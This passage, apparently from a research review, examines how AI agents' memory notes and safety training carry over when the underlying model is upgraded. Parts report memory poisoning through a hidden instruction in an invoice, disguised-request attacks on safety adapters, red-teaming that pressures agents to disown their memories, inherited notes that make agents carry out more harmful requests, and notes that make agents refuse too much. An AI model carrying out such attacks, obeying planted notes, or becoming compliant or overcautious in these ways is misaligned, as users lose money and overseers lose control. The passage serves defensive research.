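Only on-policy distillation has transferred safety between models from different developers, and it requires the most work. The company needs a running teacher model, safety prompts and enough computing power to retrain the new model. SafeGene and Neural Weight Translation take little work to apply repeatedly, but only while the underlying model stays the same. A full upgrade would usually require remaking the adapter or the translator.

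The best evidence on unfamiliar requests comes from Arazzi and colleagues, who left whole professional fields out of the translator's training. On the four base models they tested this way, the share of answers that one safety judge rated harmful was 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points higher than when the translator was trained on the field. They also disguised requests by reversing the word order. By the same judge's ratings, these attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time on unrepaired adapters and 32.7% on repaired ones, which is still far too high for an assistant that handles payments.

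These tests mostly cover harms that nearly every developer wants to prevent. They do not show whether a method would preserve a more specific rule, such as one that lets the finance assistant explain a payslip or help a user report an error in it, but forbids it from forging one.

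## Agents kept as text files while the model changes

Methods for reusing safety training change or steer the new model. Some developers instead leave the model unchanged and keep nearly everything specific to their agent in text files, which they give to each new model. A goal file like the one Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed is one example, written by a person. The agents in this section also add preferences, facts and lessons from past tasks to their own files as they work.

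### Weights plus text

Letta, a company that makes software for running long-lived agents, explained the reasoning in a December 2025 post called *Continual Learning in Token Space*. The post describes an agent as a pair (θ, C), where θ is the model's weights and C is the context. Two copies of one model with different contexts can have different information and behave like different agents.

Such an agent works through a long series of tasks. If Lᵢ measures how badly it does on task i, the aim is to keep the total

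Σ Lᵢ(θ, Cᵢ)

as small as possible over months or years. Researchers have traditionally tried to do this by changing θ after each task, which is expensive and can destroy older skills. Letta proposes leaving θ alone and improving C. For example, if the finance assistant discovers that the user's bank rejects transfers after 5 p.m., it can write this down, and nobody has to train a model.

People can delete such notes, or restore an earlier copy if a change makes the agent worse. Letta, which sells tools for this, also expects agents to carry their notes through many generations of models, until the notes are more valuable than the weights. But its own formula implies that two models with the same context can behave like two different agents, so an agent may behave differently after its model is replaced, even if its notes are kept.

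The notes also need upkeep, because a context has limited room and models reason less well as it fills up. Many agents summarise everything when they run out of space, which can abruptly drop important details. Letta suggests using idle time to reorganise the notes and look for contradictions. The quality of the notes then depends on the model that reorganises them.

### Two small files in Hermes Agent

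Hermes Agent is a simple example of the design. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, its developer's documentation, the agent has two files. MEMORY.md holds up to 2,200 characters of notes about the agent's surroundings and what it has learned, typically 8 to 15 entries. USER.md holds up to 1,375 characters about the user. Together they come to a little over a page. They work as follows:

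1. At the start of a session, the program copies both files into the model's instructions. This copy stays the same until the session ends.
2. During the session, the model can use a memory tool to add an entry, change part of one or remove one. The program saves the change immediately, but the copy in the instructions includes it only from the next session.
3. If a new entry would exceed the limit, the tool returns an error, and the model has to shorten or remove older entries before it can save the new one.
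4. After a reply, the program may also run a review of the conversation, which can save notes that nobody asked for.

If MEMORY.md already holds 2,100 characters, the model must cut about 150 characters of older notes before it can add 250 new ones. A new model starts with exactly the files its predecessor left, but each time it makes room, it chooses which old notes to keep. After a few busy months, little of the old model's text may remain. The program also keeps past conversations in a searchable database, so the agent may be able to recover a lost detail if it searches for it.

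Writing notes appears to take more skill than reading them. Nous Research says users most often complain that an agent replied that it would remember something but had no memory of it in the next session. Usually the model had not used the memory tool to save it. Models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters often fail to use the tool this way, though they can read existing entries easily. A user who switches to a small model to save money might therefore keep all the old notes but get few new ones.

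### An agent that ran on seven Claude models

Pondsiders' *How I Persist* (May 2026) describes an agent called Alpha that has run on seven Claude models, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.7. Alpha wrote the text in the first person after discussing it with its user, Jeffery. Alpha counts seven model changes, although seven models make only six changes.

Alpha has about 2.9 million tokens of text, far more than Hermes Agent. The context always includes roughly 20,000 tokens of notes, along with recent pages of a diary that each session leaves for the next. The rest is mostly short memories, about 17,000 of them. When Jeffery sends a message, a small helper model turns it into a few searches, and the program uses embeddings to find related memories. It usually adds three to six of them to the context before Claude reads the message.

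At an average length of 164 tokens, six memories total about 1,000 tokens out of 2.8 million. The memories Alpha can use in a given reply therefore depend heavily on the helper model and the search, which can stay the same when the Claude model changes.

The account documents how a working system stores and finds its memories, and how it has grown. It is good evidence that a person can keep using one body of text through repeated upgrades. It also claims that Alpha is still "the same person", but the main support for this is that Alpha says yes when Jeffery asks. Most capable models would probably say yes after reading a context that described who they were and what they had been through, and they could do so whether or not their values matched the previous model's.

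Pondsiders reports no comparison of how the different models handled the same decisions. During this period, Jeffery and the agent also rebuilt the memory system's recall function twice and redesigned the way it stores memories in March 2026, so it would have been hard to tell whether the model or the memory system had caused any change in behaviour. A better test would be to give each model the same files and difficult requests, and compare what each agreed to do. That would measure some of the agent's values, but it would not settle whether the agent was the same individual.

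An agent's statements about its identity also depend on the model and on how strongly someone challenges them. For *Red-teaming the Context Constitution* (2026), Letta gave several models the same memories and had another model play a user who spent up to 20 turns trying to persuade the agent to disown its past. In one scenario, an administrator mentions having just replaced the agent's model, then asks whether the agent feels like a new entity and wants to start fresh.

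Claude Opus 4.7 resisted this pressure best, and instructions that stressed a lasting identity helped every model. Even with those instructions, an Opus 4.7 agent eventually agreed that its memories did not come from its own past conversations. Letta counts such answers as failures because they conflict with its principles for agents, but a model that attributes its notes to an earlier model may be correct.

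It matters more whether the model still uses the notes. In another scenario, the user claimed that the model's general knowledge was a better guide to their past work than the stored history. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro immediately agreed to stop consulting the history, while Claude Opus kept relying on it. If the finance company's model also stopped consulting its notes, the company would lose the benefit of them, even if they were perfectly preserved.

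### Lessons that coding agents pass to each other

Programming tasks make it easier to measure whether notes still help after a change of model. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted tasks from six collections. A model judged whether each attempt had succeeded and wrote notes about it. For each new task, the program added the three most relevant notes to the agent's instructions. These notes always came from other collections, so the agent couldn't simply copy an earlier solution.

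The researchers compared four kinds of note. Without notes, GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of tasks within three attempts.

| What the notes contained | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A full log of commands and their results | 53.4% |
| A reusable sequence of commands | 53.8% |
| A summary of what happened and why | 54.6% |
| A general lesson, without details of the task | 56.0% |

An agent given detailed notes can copy something that doesn't fit. In one case, an agent followed the log of an earlier job and got an error. General lessons are safer because they mostly describe working habits, such as writing a quick test to check a repair. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from passing on a particular algorithm.

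Good working habits should help any model, so Kim and colleagues also swapped general lessons between models. The table shows the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over three collections.

| Model doing the task | No notes | Notes from another model | Its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
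| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |

Every model did better with another model's notes than with none. Each did best with its own notes, except Qwen3-Coder, which did equally well with another model's. Notes from Qwen3-Coder, the weakest of the three, helped GPT-5-mini. This is encouraging for upgrades, where the old model is usually weaker.

The gains are small, however. DeepSeek's notes improved GPT-5-mini's score by 0.3 points, or about one task in 300, which could easily be chance. The averages also include some losses. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repairs to real software, GPT-5-mini solved 62.3% of tasks without notes, 61.7% with DeepSeek's and 60.7% with Qwen3-Coder's.

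Even general lessons can do harm when an agent misapplies them. Kim and colleagues found that some agents trusted their own superficial checks and missed the task's actual requirements. Others followed a familiar procedure that broke the new task's rules. The finance assistant might similarly learn to compare each bill with last month's, then approve a fraudulent bill because the amount matched.

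### When another model's advice makes things worse

A model can also do worse with another model's notes than with no notes. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models notes that a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, had produced while solving maths and programming problems. The table shows average accuracy on four tests.

| Source of the notes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
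| No notes | 57.1% | 41.7% |
| The model's own work | 59.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B's work | 55.0% | 36.3% |
| MemCollab | 71.6% | 53.9% |

Chang and colleagues think this happens because notes mix what a problem requires with the tendencies of the model that solved it. For example, a large model might tend to use a method that a small one cannot carry out reliably. The coding models in Kim and colleagues' experiment may have done better because their notes were deliberately general or because the models were more capable. Neither study tested these explanations.

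MemCollab tries to separate the useful part of a note from the habits by comparing several models' solutions to the same problem:

1. Two or more models solve a practice problem with a known answer.
2. The program chooses a preferred solution. This is normally the strongest model's, but if that model is wrong and another is right, the program chooses a correct solution instead.
3. A model compares the preferred solution with each of the others. It writes short rules that state what to do and what mistake to avoid.
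4. The program stores each rule with the type of problem and the names of the two models compared.
5. For a new problem, the program looks for rules about the same type of problem. It keeps only those from comparisons that involved the current model, then supplies the most relevant ones.

In one probability problem, a model wrongly treated events as independent, while the preferred solution accounted for how earlier events affected later ones. The resulting rule is to work through the dependent cases and not assume independence. On a similar problem, an agent made the same mistake without the rule but found the correct answer with it.

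Comparing solutions helped even with a single model. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose to 67.5% when its notes came from comparing its own attempts. Llama-3-8B reached only 45.0% this way, so most of its improvement required a second model. Qwen2.5-32B also improved with MemCollab, from 75.6% with its own notes to 79.6% when paired with Qwen2.5-7B.

To use MemCollab for an upgrade, the finance company would need to save the old model's solutions to a set of practice problems before retiring it, then run the new model on the same problems. The researchers used 1,000 problems from each maths collection. Rules from comparisons between older models would not pass the filter in step 5, because the new model was not part of those comparisons. The method also relies on answers that a program can check, so the company could use it for adding up bills, but it would be hard to use for tactful refusals.

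### Learning when not to answer

Some questions have no good answer, and an agent should decline them or ask for clarification. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, tested whether notes help with this, using agents that could search Wikipedia. Half of the 400 test questions in each collection were unanswerable, for example because they relied on a false premise. The overall score is

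0.7 × accuracy on answerable questions + 0.3 × acceptable responses to unanswerable ones

so an agent with 50% accuracy and 30% acceptable responses scores 44. The researchers built notes from 200 practice questions using four existing methods, then swapped the notes between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Without notes, the models scored 41.6 and 42.0 on one collection, called KUQ. With notes, they scored as follows.

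| Method of making notes | DeepSeek, own notes | DeepSeek, Qwen's notes | Qwen, own notes | Qwen, DeepSeek's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expel | 46.0 | 44.0 | 44.4 | 43.4 |
| MemEvolve | 47.9 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| AWM | 45.3 | 46.5 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| AgentKB | 41.7 | 39.7 | 38.5 | 38.6 |

Notes borrowed from another model beat no notes in six of eight cases. They also beat the model's own notes in four, though once by only 0.1 points. How the notes were made mattered at least as much as which model wrote them.

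Changing the questions reduced the notes' benefit more than changing the model did. On average across both models and all four methods, a model's own notes added about 1.5 points on KUQ, and the other model's notes added 1.3. Notes a model had made from a different collection of questions added only 0.2. A company might therefore get more use from its old notes after switching to a new model than after switching to a new kind of task.

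The improvement came mainly from greater caution. Across two collections, notes raised the rate of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions by an average of 11.3 points for DeepSeek but only 2.9 for Qwen. The added caution also lowered both models' accuracy on ordinary questions by more than two points.

Caution from different sources can add up too. On KUQ, adding a fixed, human-written instruction about unanswerable questions raised DeepSeek's acceptable responses from 19.5% to 60.7% and lowered its accuracy from 51.0% to 44.7%. Adding Expel's notes as well raised acceptable responses to 87.5% and lowered accuracy to 38.0%. Notes written to restrain a reckless model could therefore make a more careful successor refuse too much.

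### Memory rot

Notes can deteriorate even if the model never changes, because outdated ones accumulate. Letta's *Evaluating Memory in Production Agents*, published in July 2026, calls this memory rot. The company tested how well different models maintain and follow an agent's memory, using profiles based on its own agents. One agent already had three dated corrections about ordering for the office when the user complained again. Claude Fable 5 worked out a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth correction.

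A model's other abilities are a poor guide to how well it will manage notes. GLM-5.2 does well on coding tests but was one of the weakest models at writing and following memory in Letta's test. If a company chose its next model by coding scores alone, its agent's notes might get worse. Letta keeps the test private and had a model grade the results, so outsiders cannot easily check the rankings.

Tidying up notes can also damage them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents kept updating their notes as they gained experience. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the problems its notes came from. Each update rewrites the results of earlier ones, so small errors build up. After 400 steps on a series of puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points higher than the default when it could not rewrite existing notes, and 26.8 points higher than the default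 when it also could not see them while writing new ones.

Letta describes the same tendency in its June 2026 post *Memory Models*, saying that notes become vague and lose detail after repeated refinement, and that they do not guide different models consistently. The company is developing models that specialize in writing memory, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize these problems. Still, the puzzle experiments support its point about repeated rewriting.

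For example, the finance assistant's note about the rent may already omit the date the lease ends. A later rewrite could shorten the note to "pays rent early in the month", and the next model may receive only that version.

A new model may also delete a note that should stay. In one of the July tests, Letta found that Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a legitimate standing instruction for one an attacker had planted, and permanently removed it. A written safety rule is therefore sure to survive an upgrade only if the agent lacks permission to edit it.

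### Harm that persists with the notes

Accurate notes about harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes on their experience with ordinary web and household tasks, without changing the models' weights. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests with the notes than without them, on all three sets of tests. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

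A longer context can affect a model's behaviour by itself, so the researchers ran a control in which they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the web tasks rose from 37% to 51% when agents updated their notes as they worked, but only to 38% with the extra instructions. The contents of the notes must therefore have caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the notes describing how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

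The problem persisted as the agents gained experience. The researchers didn't move notes between models, but every model they tested became less safe, so a successor that inherited such notes probably would too. A company that tested its new model with an empty memory would miss this. The choice of model still matters a great deal, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 with notes carried out fewer harmful web requests than GPT-4o without them.

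Safety can also decline suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose behaviour remained stable until the 60th round of use and then became much less safe. The study also found agents relying on simple shortcuts that had coincided with success. For example, if users gave the finance assistant high ratings whenever it paid a bill without asking questions, its notes might begin to recommend asking fewer questions.

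Someone may also plant a false note. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to remember that payments to this supplier never need confirmation. If the assistant saves that instruction, the program may load it in every later session. The false note would survive a model upgrade as easily as the note about the rent, and the new model would have no memory of the invoice it came from.

### Provenance, review, expiry and deletion

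The most basic safeguard is to record where each note came from. AAIF's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* recommends storing who wrote a note, when, and what the relevant files contained at the time, so a program can detect when the note is out of date. It also recommends deciding what each note may be used for. A note good enough to help write an explanation should not be enough to authorise a change to a live system.

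For the finance assistant, the rent note might have a record like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Note | Rent is due on the 3rd |
| Source | The user's message of 12 March |
| Written by | The assistant, using the old model |
| Valid until | 31 August, when the lease ends |
| Permitted use | Reminders, but not approving payments |

The program has to enforce the last two fields itself, because a model may ignore a label. AAIF cites tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored text came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. A rate of 33.3% is still far too high for an assistant that can move money.

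A person can also review notes before the agent saves them. Hermes Agent has a setting, off by default, that holds notes from the background review until the user approves or rejects them. A user who receives many of these requests may stop reading them carefully. The program also scans new entries for invisible characters and for text that resembles a planted instruction, and Nous Research says it blocks anything that matches. An attacker may still find wording that the scan misses.

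Expiry dates deal with facts that were true when the agent saved them but may later become false. A size limit like the one in Hermes Agent does not, because it makes the model remove notes when space runs out, whether or not they are still true. Some notes, such as a user's name, need no expiry date, but a temporary permission should always have one.

Deleting a fact is easy if it appears in only one place. Letta calls forgetting trivial for this reason, but an agent that reorganises its notes may have merged the fact into several of them. Hermes Agent also keeps past conversations in its database, so deleting an entry from MEMORY.md may leave the original statement where the agent can find it again. To make an agent forget a debt, a user would have to delete the note, the conversation and any lesson the agent drew from them.

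Before an upgrade, the finance company should copy all the files and put its payment rules in a file that the assistant cannot edit. It can then run the new model on the same test requests twice, once with the inherited notes and once with an empty memory. If the assistant is less careful when it has the notes, the company can remove them in batches until it finds the ones responsible.

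## Memory written by one model and read by another

When a new model inherits its predecessor's notes and gets a fact wrong, the old model may have left the fact out, the search may have missed it, or the new model may have misread it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) separates these causes experimentally and tests whether the damage can be repaired. Chang and colleagues had found that one model's lessons about solving tasks could make another model worse. Goyal and Ray instead studied memory for facts, where a program can check every answer.

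### Four ways to store the same history

Goyal and Ray generated 48 artificial histories from scripts and wrote 160 questions about each. Some questions require a single fact. Others involve facts that changed, contradictory statements, things with more than one name, or several facts that the model must combine. The answers are random codes, so a model can't have learned them in training and has almost no chance of guessing them.

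Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each served as writer and as reader. The researchers stored every history in four formats:

- **Full transcript.** The reader receives the whole history with each question.
- **Retrieved passages.** A program cuts the transcript into passages of about 512 characters and uses embeddings to pick eight for each question.
- **Notes.** A model condenses the history in its own words, using at most 128 KiB (about 130,000 characters).
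- **Fixed-schema records.** A model stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". The researchers fixed the list of relations in advance, and the model fills in the values.

Only notes and records need a model to write them. The table shows each model's accuracy before any upgrade, when it reads notes and records it wrote itself.

| Format | Llama | Qwen |
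|---|---|---|
| Fixed-schema records | 85% | 99% |
| Full transcript | 71% | 91% |
| Retrieved passages | 53% | 56% |
| Notes | 38% | 47% |

Notes were the least accurate format for both models, even though neither had to deal with another model's writing.

### Retained performance in both directions

To measure what an upgrade costs, Goyal and Ray compare two scores for the new model, one with the store it inherited and one with a store it wrote itself from the same history:

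retained performance = (accuracy with inherited store − chance) / (accuracy with own store − chance)

The chance score is practically zero. A value of 1 means the new model loses nothing by inheriting the store, and 0.8 means it keeps 80% of what it could have achieved. The same model reads in both cases, so a weak reader doesn't make the inherited store look bad.

For notes, the four combinations of writer and reader scored as follows.

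| | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama wrote the notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen wrote the notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |

If a company replaces Llama with Qwen, retained performance is 33.9 / 47.2, or about 0.72. If it replaces Qwen with Llama, the figure is 47.5 / 37.6, or about 1.26, because Llama does better with Qwen's notes than with its own.

Most of the difference in scores comes from which model wrote the notes. Qwen's notes scored 11.6 percentage points higher than Llama's, averaged over both readers, while the choice of reader changed the score by only 2 points, averaged over both writers. With both effects removed, a model's advantage with its own notes is about 1.7 points. An earlier check on separate histories, with a limit of 160 KiB, also favored Qwen's notes, which kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the questions in about 143 KiB. Llama's kept 64.5% in about 159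 KiB.

Retained performance can differ from what users notice. A company that moved from Llama to Qwen and kept the old notes would see accuracy fall from 37.6% to 33.9%. It would miss an improvement larger than that drop, since Qwen could have reached 47.2% with its own notes. If the company moved from Qwen to Llama instead, users would see almost no change.

Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray saved a signed plan with four tests. One tested the prediction that notes would lose more than five points of retained performance, averaged over both directions. The data did not support this, because the gain in one direction more than offset the loss in the other, leaving inherited notes 1.47 points ahead on average. A second prediction, that notes would lose at least five points more than fixed-schema records, also failed.

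The large shifts in each direction, which are emphasized in the paper's abstract, are more useful to a company than the average, because an upgrade goes only one way. However, they come from a single pair of models and do not support a general claim that notes transfer badly. They suggest that good notes transfer well but poor notes stay poor, which is a problem for most upgrades because the weaker model wrote the notes.

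### Where the facts went missing

Goyal and Ray then asked the questions again under two easier conditions. In one, they gave the reader the exact stored items that contained the answer, so a failed search could not affect the result. In the other, they gave it the original event from the history, so the writer's omissions could not affect the result either. The percentages below follow from the losses the paper reports, averaged over both models.

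| Format | Normal reading | With the right stored items | With the original event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 42% | 45% | 92% |
| Retrieved passages | 55% | 91% | 92% |

With notes, giving the reader the right note raised accuracy by only about 4 points, while giving it the original event added another 47. About 80% of the lost accuracy therefore arose when the model wrote the notes. With retrieved passages, 81% of the loss came from the search, which found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. Goyal and Ray used a deliberately simple search, and a better one would probably miss less. The remaining 8% of answers were wrong even when the reader had the original event. The reader caused some of those errors, and others may come from difficult questions.

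Memory systems may write worse notes when conversations are longer. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, joined several chat sessions together and had a widely used memory system, Mem0, take notes on the result. As they added sessions, the system produced fewer notes and less text in total, and answers based on the notes became less accurate. Writing notes can also take a lot of computing. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, four memory systems sent their models between 2 and 21 times as many tokens as the conversation contained.

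The new model might answer wrongly because a fact is missing from its predecessor's notes or because it struggles with their phrasing. Goyal and Ray tested the second explanation by having each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style. Phrasing does not seem to have been the main problem, since accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes and by 4.2 when Llama rewrote Qwen's. However, Llama rewrote only 42% of the notes it was meant to, and 46% of its rewrites lost exact names or codes.

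Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, found that models had a much larger advantage when reading their own notes. They tested seven models in every combination of writer and reader on two sets of multi-step questions. Models scored 13.7 points higher with their own notes on one set and 25.9 points higher on the other, measured by how closely the words of their answers matched the correct ones. The researchers then trained two small models, one to put notes into a neutral form and the other to adapt them to the reader. This eliminated the advantage of a model's own notes and nearly doubled average scores.

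The type of note may explain much of the disagreement. In Yang and colleagues' study, the writing models recorded intermediate evidence for a problem that another model would finish, and they were told not to state the answer. For a question about which of two film directors was younger, one note gave one director's birth year and a plan to look up the other's. Unfinished reasoning like this probably depends more on which model wrote it than a stored deadline does. In that example, the trained rewriter also added the missing year from the retrieved evidence, so it changed the note's content as well as its style. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used only 34 questions per collection.

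The same memories can produce different scores depending on which model reads them. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tested a Gemini model and Qwen3-32B on the same memories from six memory systems. Five systems scored lower with Qwen3, by up to 15.6 points, but the ranking stayed the same except that two neighbouring systems swapped places. A company that ranks memory systems using its current model could therefore find that the ranking mostly holds after an upgrade, even if the scores change.

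### Why fixed-schema records barely changed

Scores were almost the same whichever model wrote the fixed-schema records. Llama scored 84.6% with its own records and 84.5% with Qwen's, while Qwen scored 98.8% with either.

The schema leaves the writing model few decisions. A model taking notes on a project chooses whether to mention the deadline, how to phrase it and whether to merge it with something else. A model filling in records only has to find the deadline and copy it into the right field. Two different models that both find the deadline will produce the same record, and both follow the same rules for reading it.

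For the finance assistant, a schema for regular payments might include the payee, the amount, the due day and the end date. The old model would then have had a field for the end of the lease in August, a detail it might have left out of a free-form note. But the schema would have no field for a fact nobody had anticipated, such as the user's request to pay the landlord's sister while he is abroad.

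The main limit on the finding is that Goyal and Ray built their schema from the same event fields that their scripts used to generate the histories. They did this before seeing any results and did not adjust the schema to improve accuracy, but it was still designed for the facts the models would meet. Both readers did better with the records than with the full transcript, even though the transcript contains everything the records do, which suggests that the schema suited the test unusually well. In a real conversation, a company would have to guess in advance which facts will matter. The readers also looked up records by a different method from the one they used for notes, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in method.

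### Replacing the embedding model

For retrieved passages, changing the embedding model is the greater risk, because embeddings from the old and new models are not comparable even when they have the same number of dimensions.

| Text | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Note about rent | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Note about groceries | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Question about rent | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

A search program can compare two embeddings by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers and adding the results. When either model embeds both the question and the notes, the question scores 1 with the rent note and 0 with the groceries note. But if the program embeds the question with the new model and searches notes embedded with the old one, it compares (0, 1) with (1, 0) for rent and gets 0. For groceries it compares (0, 1) with (0, 1) and gets 1. It returns the groceries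 note, which is wrong, and gives no error message because both embeddings have the expected two numbers.

Goyal and Ray tested a milder case, an upgrade of the embedding model bge-large-en from version 1.0 to 1.5. Both versions produce embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The cosine similarity between the two versions' embeddings was 0.904, so they were close but not interchangeable.

| Search index | Correct answers | Evidence found |
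|---|---|---|
| All old embeddings | 42.6% | 48% |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 52% |
| All new embeddings | 54.5% | 60% |
| Ideal choice between old and new | 59.6% | 65% |

Converting the whole index raised accuracy by 11.90 points, while converting half of it raised accuracy by only 4.96. In the planned test, the data supported the prediction that the gap would exceed five points. A company could easily fail to notice that its conversion had stopped halfway, because the program would keep running and give better answers than before, even though more than half of the improvement was missing.

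The last row gives the score for a hypothetical program that always picks whichever index, old or new, contains the answer. Nobody could build one, but its score shows that the old embeddings found some passages that the new ones missed. Goyal and Ray recommend building a complete new index next to the old one and switching only when it is ready.

For a collection of many millions of documents, a complete conversion can take days of computing. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposes translating each new question into the old model's coordinates so that the old index can stay in use. The simplest version looks for a rotation R that minimizes

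Σ ‖Rbⱼ − aⱼ‖²

where aⱼ is the old embedding of document j and bⱼ is the new one. In the example with two numbers, the right R simply swaps them. Vejendla fitted translators to 20,000 documents out of a million. Without one, questions embedded by the new model found 59% to 72% as many of the right texts as a full conversion would have. With one, they found 95% to 99%.

*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these percentages leave out the option of keeping the old embedding model. In one typical upgrade, the old model placed 83.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten and the new one placed 88.1%, so a translator must keep 94.7% of the new model's performance to match the old one. A rotation kept 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of translator kept 64%. A translator beat the old model for only one pair of embedding models, and the margin was too small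 to count as an improvement.

The two studies also used different tests. Vejendla counted a text as right if the new model would have chosen it, and used documents similar to those in the collection as questions. Zhao and colleagues relied on separate judgements of which documents were relevant. Their test is closer to what the finance assistant needs, because its users ask short questions about longer notes.

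Zhao and colleagues had more success with a gradual method. The old index proposes candidates for each question, and the new model embeds those candidates and ranks them. The program keeps the new embeddings, so the conversion advances as people use the system. In the same upgrade, this came within 0.23 points of the new model's performance after converting 26.4% of the documents. If a collection has N documents and each question brings up K candidates, the expected share converted after m questions is at most

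1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

With 10,000 documents, 50 candidates per question and 100 questions, the program would convert about 39% of the documents. The actual share is usually lower because popular documents come up repeatedly. The program must still convert the rest before the company can retire the old index, so the method delays the work without reducing it.

A personal assistant rarely needs any of this. In Goyal and Ray's experiment, re-embedding a whole history cost about 1.3 cents.

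### Repairing notes after the upgrade

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair inherited stores, using the new model for every repair. They set a target of 90% of the accuracy that the new model would reach with a fresh store of its own, and gave each method three possible budgets. The table shows how many of the 48 histories reached the target.

| Repair | Qwen replaces Llama | Llama replaces Qwen | Typical cost per success |
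|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes from the notes alone | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rebuild the notes from the original history | 34 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Re-embed the passages | 48 | 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild the fixed-schema records | 48 | 48 | Almost nothing |

Rebuilding notes from the original history beat rewriting them by an average of 8.9 points across all three budgets and both directions, which supported the last of the four planned predictions. However, only Qwen made successful repairs, reaching the 90% target for 34 histories and a 99% target for 22. Llama reached neither target for any history because every attempt hit the output length limit before finishing. A higher limit might have helped, so the result doesn't show that Llama is incapable of the task. But it is a reason for a company to check whether its new model can complete a rebuild before relying on one.

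Goyal and Ray say rewriting failed because a model cannot restore facts that are missing from the notes. This explanation fits the change from Llama to Qwen, where the inherited notes had too many gaps, but it fits the change from Qwen to Llama less well. In the main experiment, Llama scored 47.5% with Qwen's unedited notes and 37.6% with its own, so its score with the inherited notes was already far above the target. If the repair test began with notes of similar quality, rewriting must have damaged them. The finance company should therefore measure how well its new model performs with the inherited notes before letting the model rewrite them.

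Without the original history, people may also be unable to correct a mistake. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an order for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The correct total is $46, but a model wrongly puts the pens at $27 and saves the note "the total is $55". If the user later says that the price of the pens was wrong, a new model can't work out the right total from that note. If the note had listed the items and left out the total, the model could have recalculated it.

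Kwon compared notes that kept only the conclusion with notes of the same length that kept the underlying figures. With conclusion-only notes, corrections almost never led to the right answer, even with the strongest models. When a weak model was instructed to save the figures first, corrections succeeded in 49% to 88% of cases. A misleading note could also be worse than an empty memory. Four of the eight models tested confidently repeated the old total, but declined to answer when they had no note. The other four usually declined in both cases, but when the program required them to fill in a field, they entered the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. The finance assistant would face the same problem with a payment form that requires an amount.

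It may also matter less which model wrote the notes if the model reading them can check the original records. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent sorts conversations into topic documents and links each statement to the messages that support it. When the documents leave something out, the model reading them can look up the original messages. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash each built a memory, and four models answered 1,540 questions from each one. All twelve combinations scored between 90.1% and 93.3%. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher with GPT-5.6 Luna's memory (92.8%) than with its own (91.2%).

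In a separate test, Fu and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna as both writer and reader. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 80.3% when they hid the original messages, and to 86.0% when they hid the topic documents instead. The original messages evidently contributed more to accuracy than the topic documents did. But the researchers hid the messages from only one model, so the small differences between writers could also be due to newer models taking better notes. Other developers have built memory systems, such as *MIGRO* (2026), around exact source records.

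Keeping every conversation reduces the user's privacy, because the records needed to rebuild any note also include everything the user would rather forget. Goyal and Ray suggest keeping an encrypted copy with restricted access and deleting it on a fixed schedule. If the company intends to rebuild its notes with a better model, it should do so before the deletion date, because afterward it will have only the notes.

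### Testing an inherited store before the switch

A full evaluation like Goyal and Ray's takes thousands of questions, so they also checked whether 20 questions per history could predict the score on the other 140. The prediction was off by about 10 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to detect a disastrous upgrade, but in a single history, a 13-point loss like Qwen's with Llama's notes would be hard to distinguish from prediction error. The short test also needs separate calibration for each format, because it overestimated accuracy by about 3 points on a format it had not been calibrated on.

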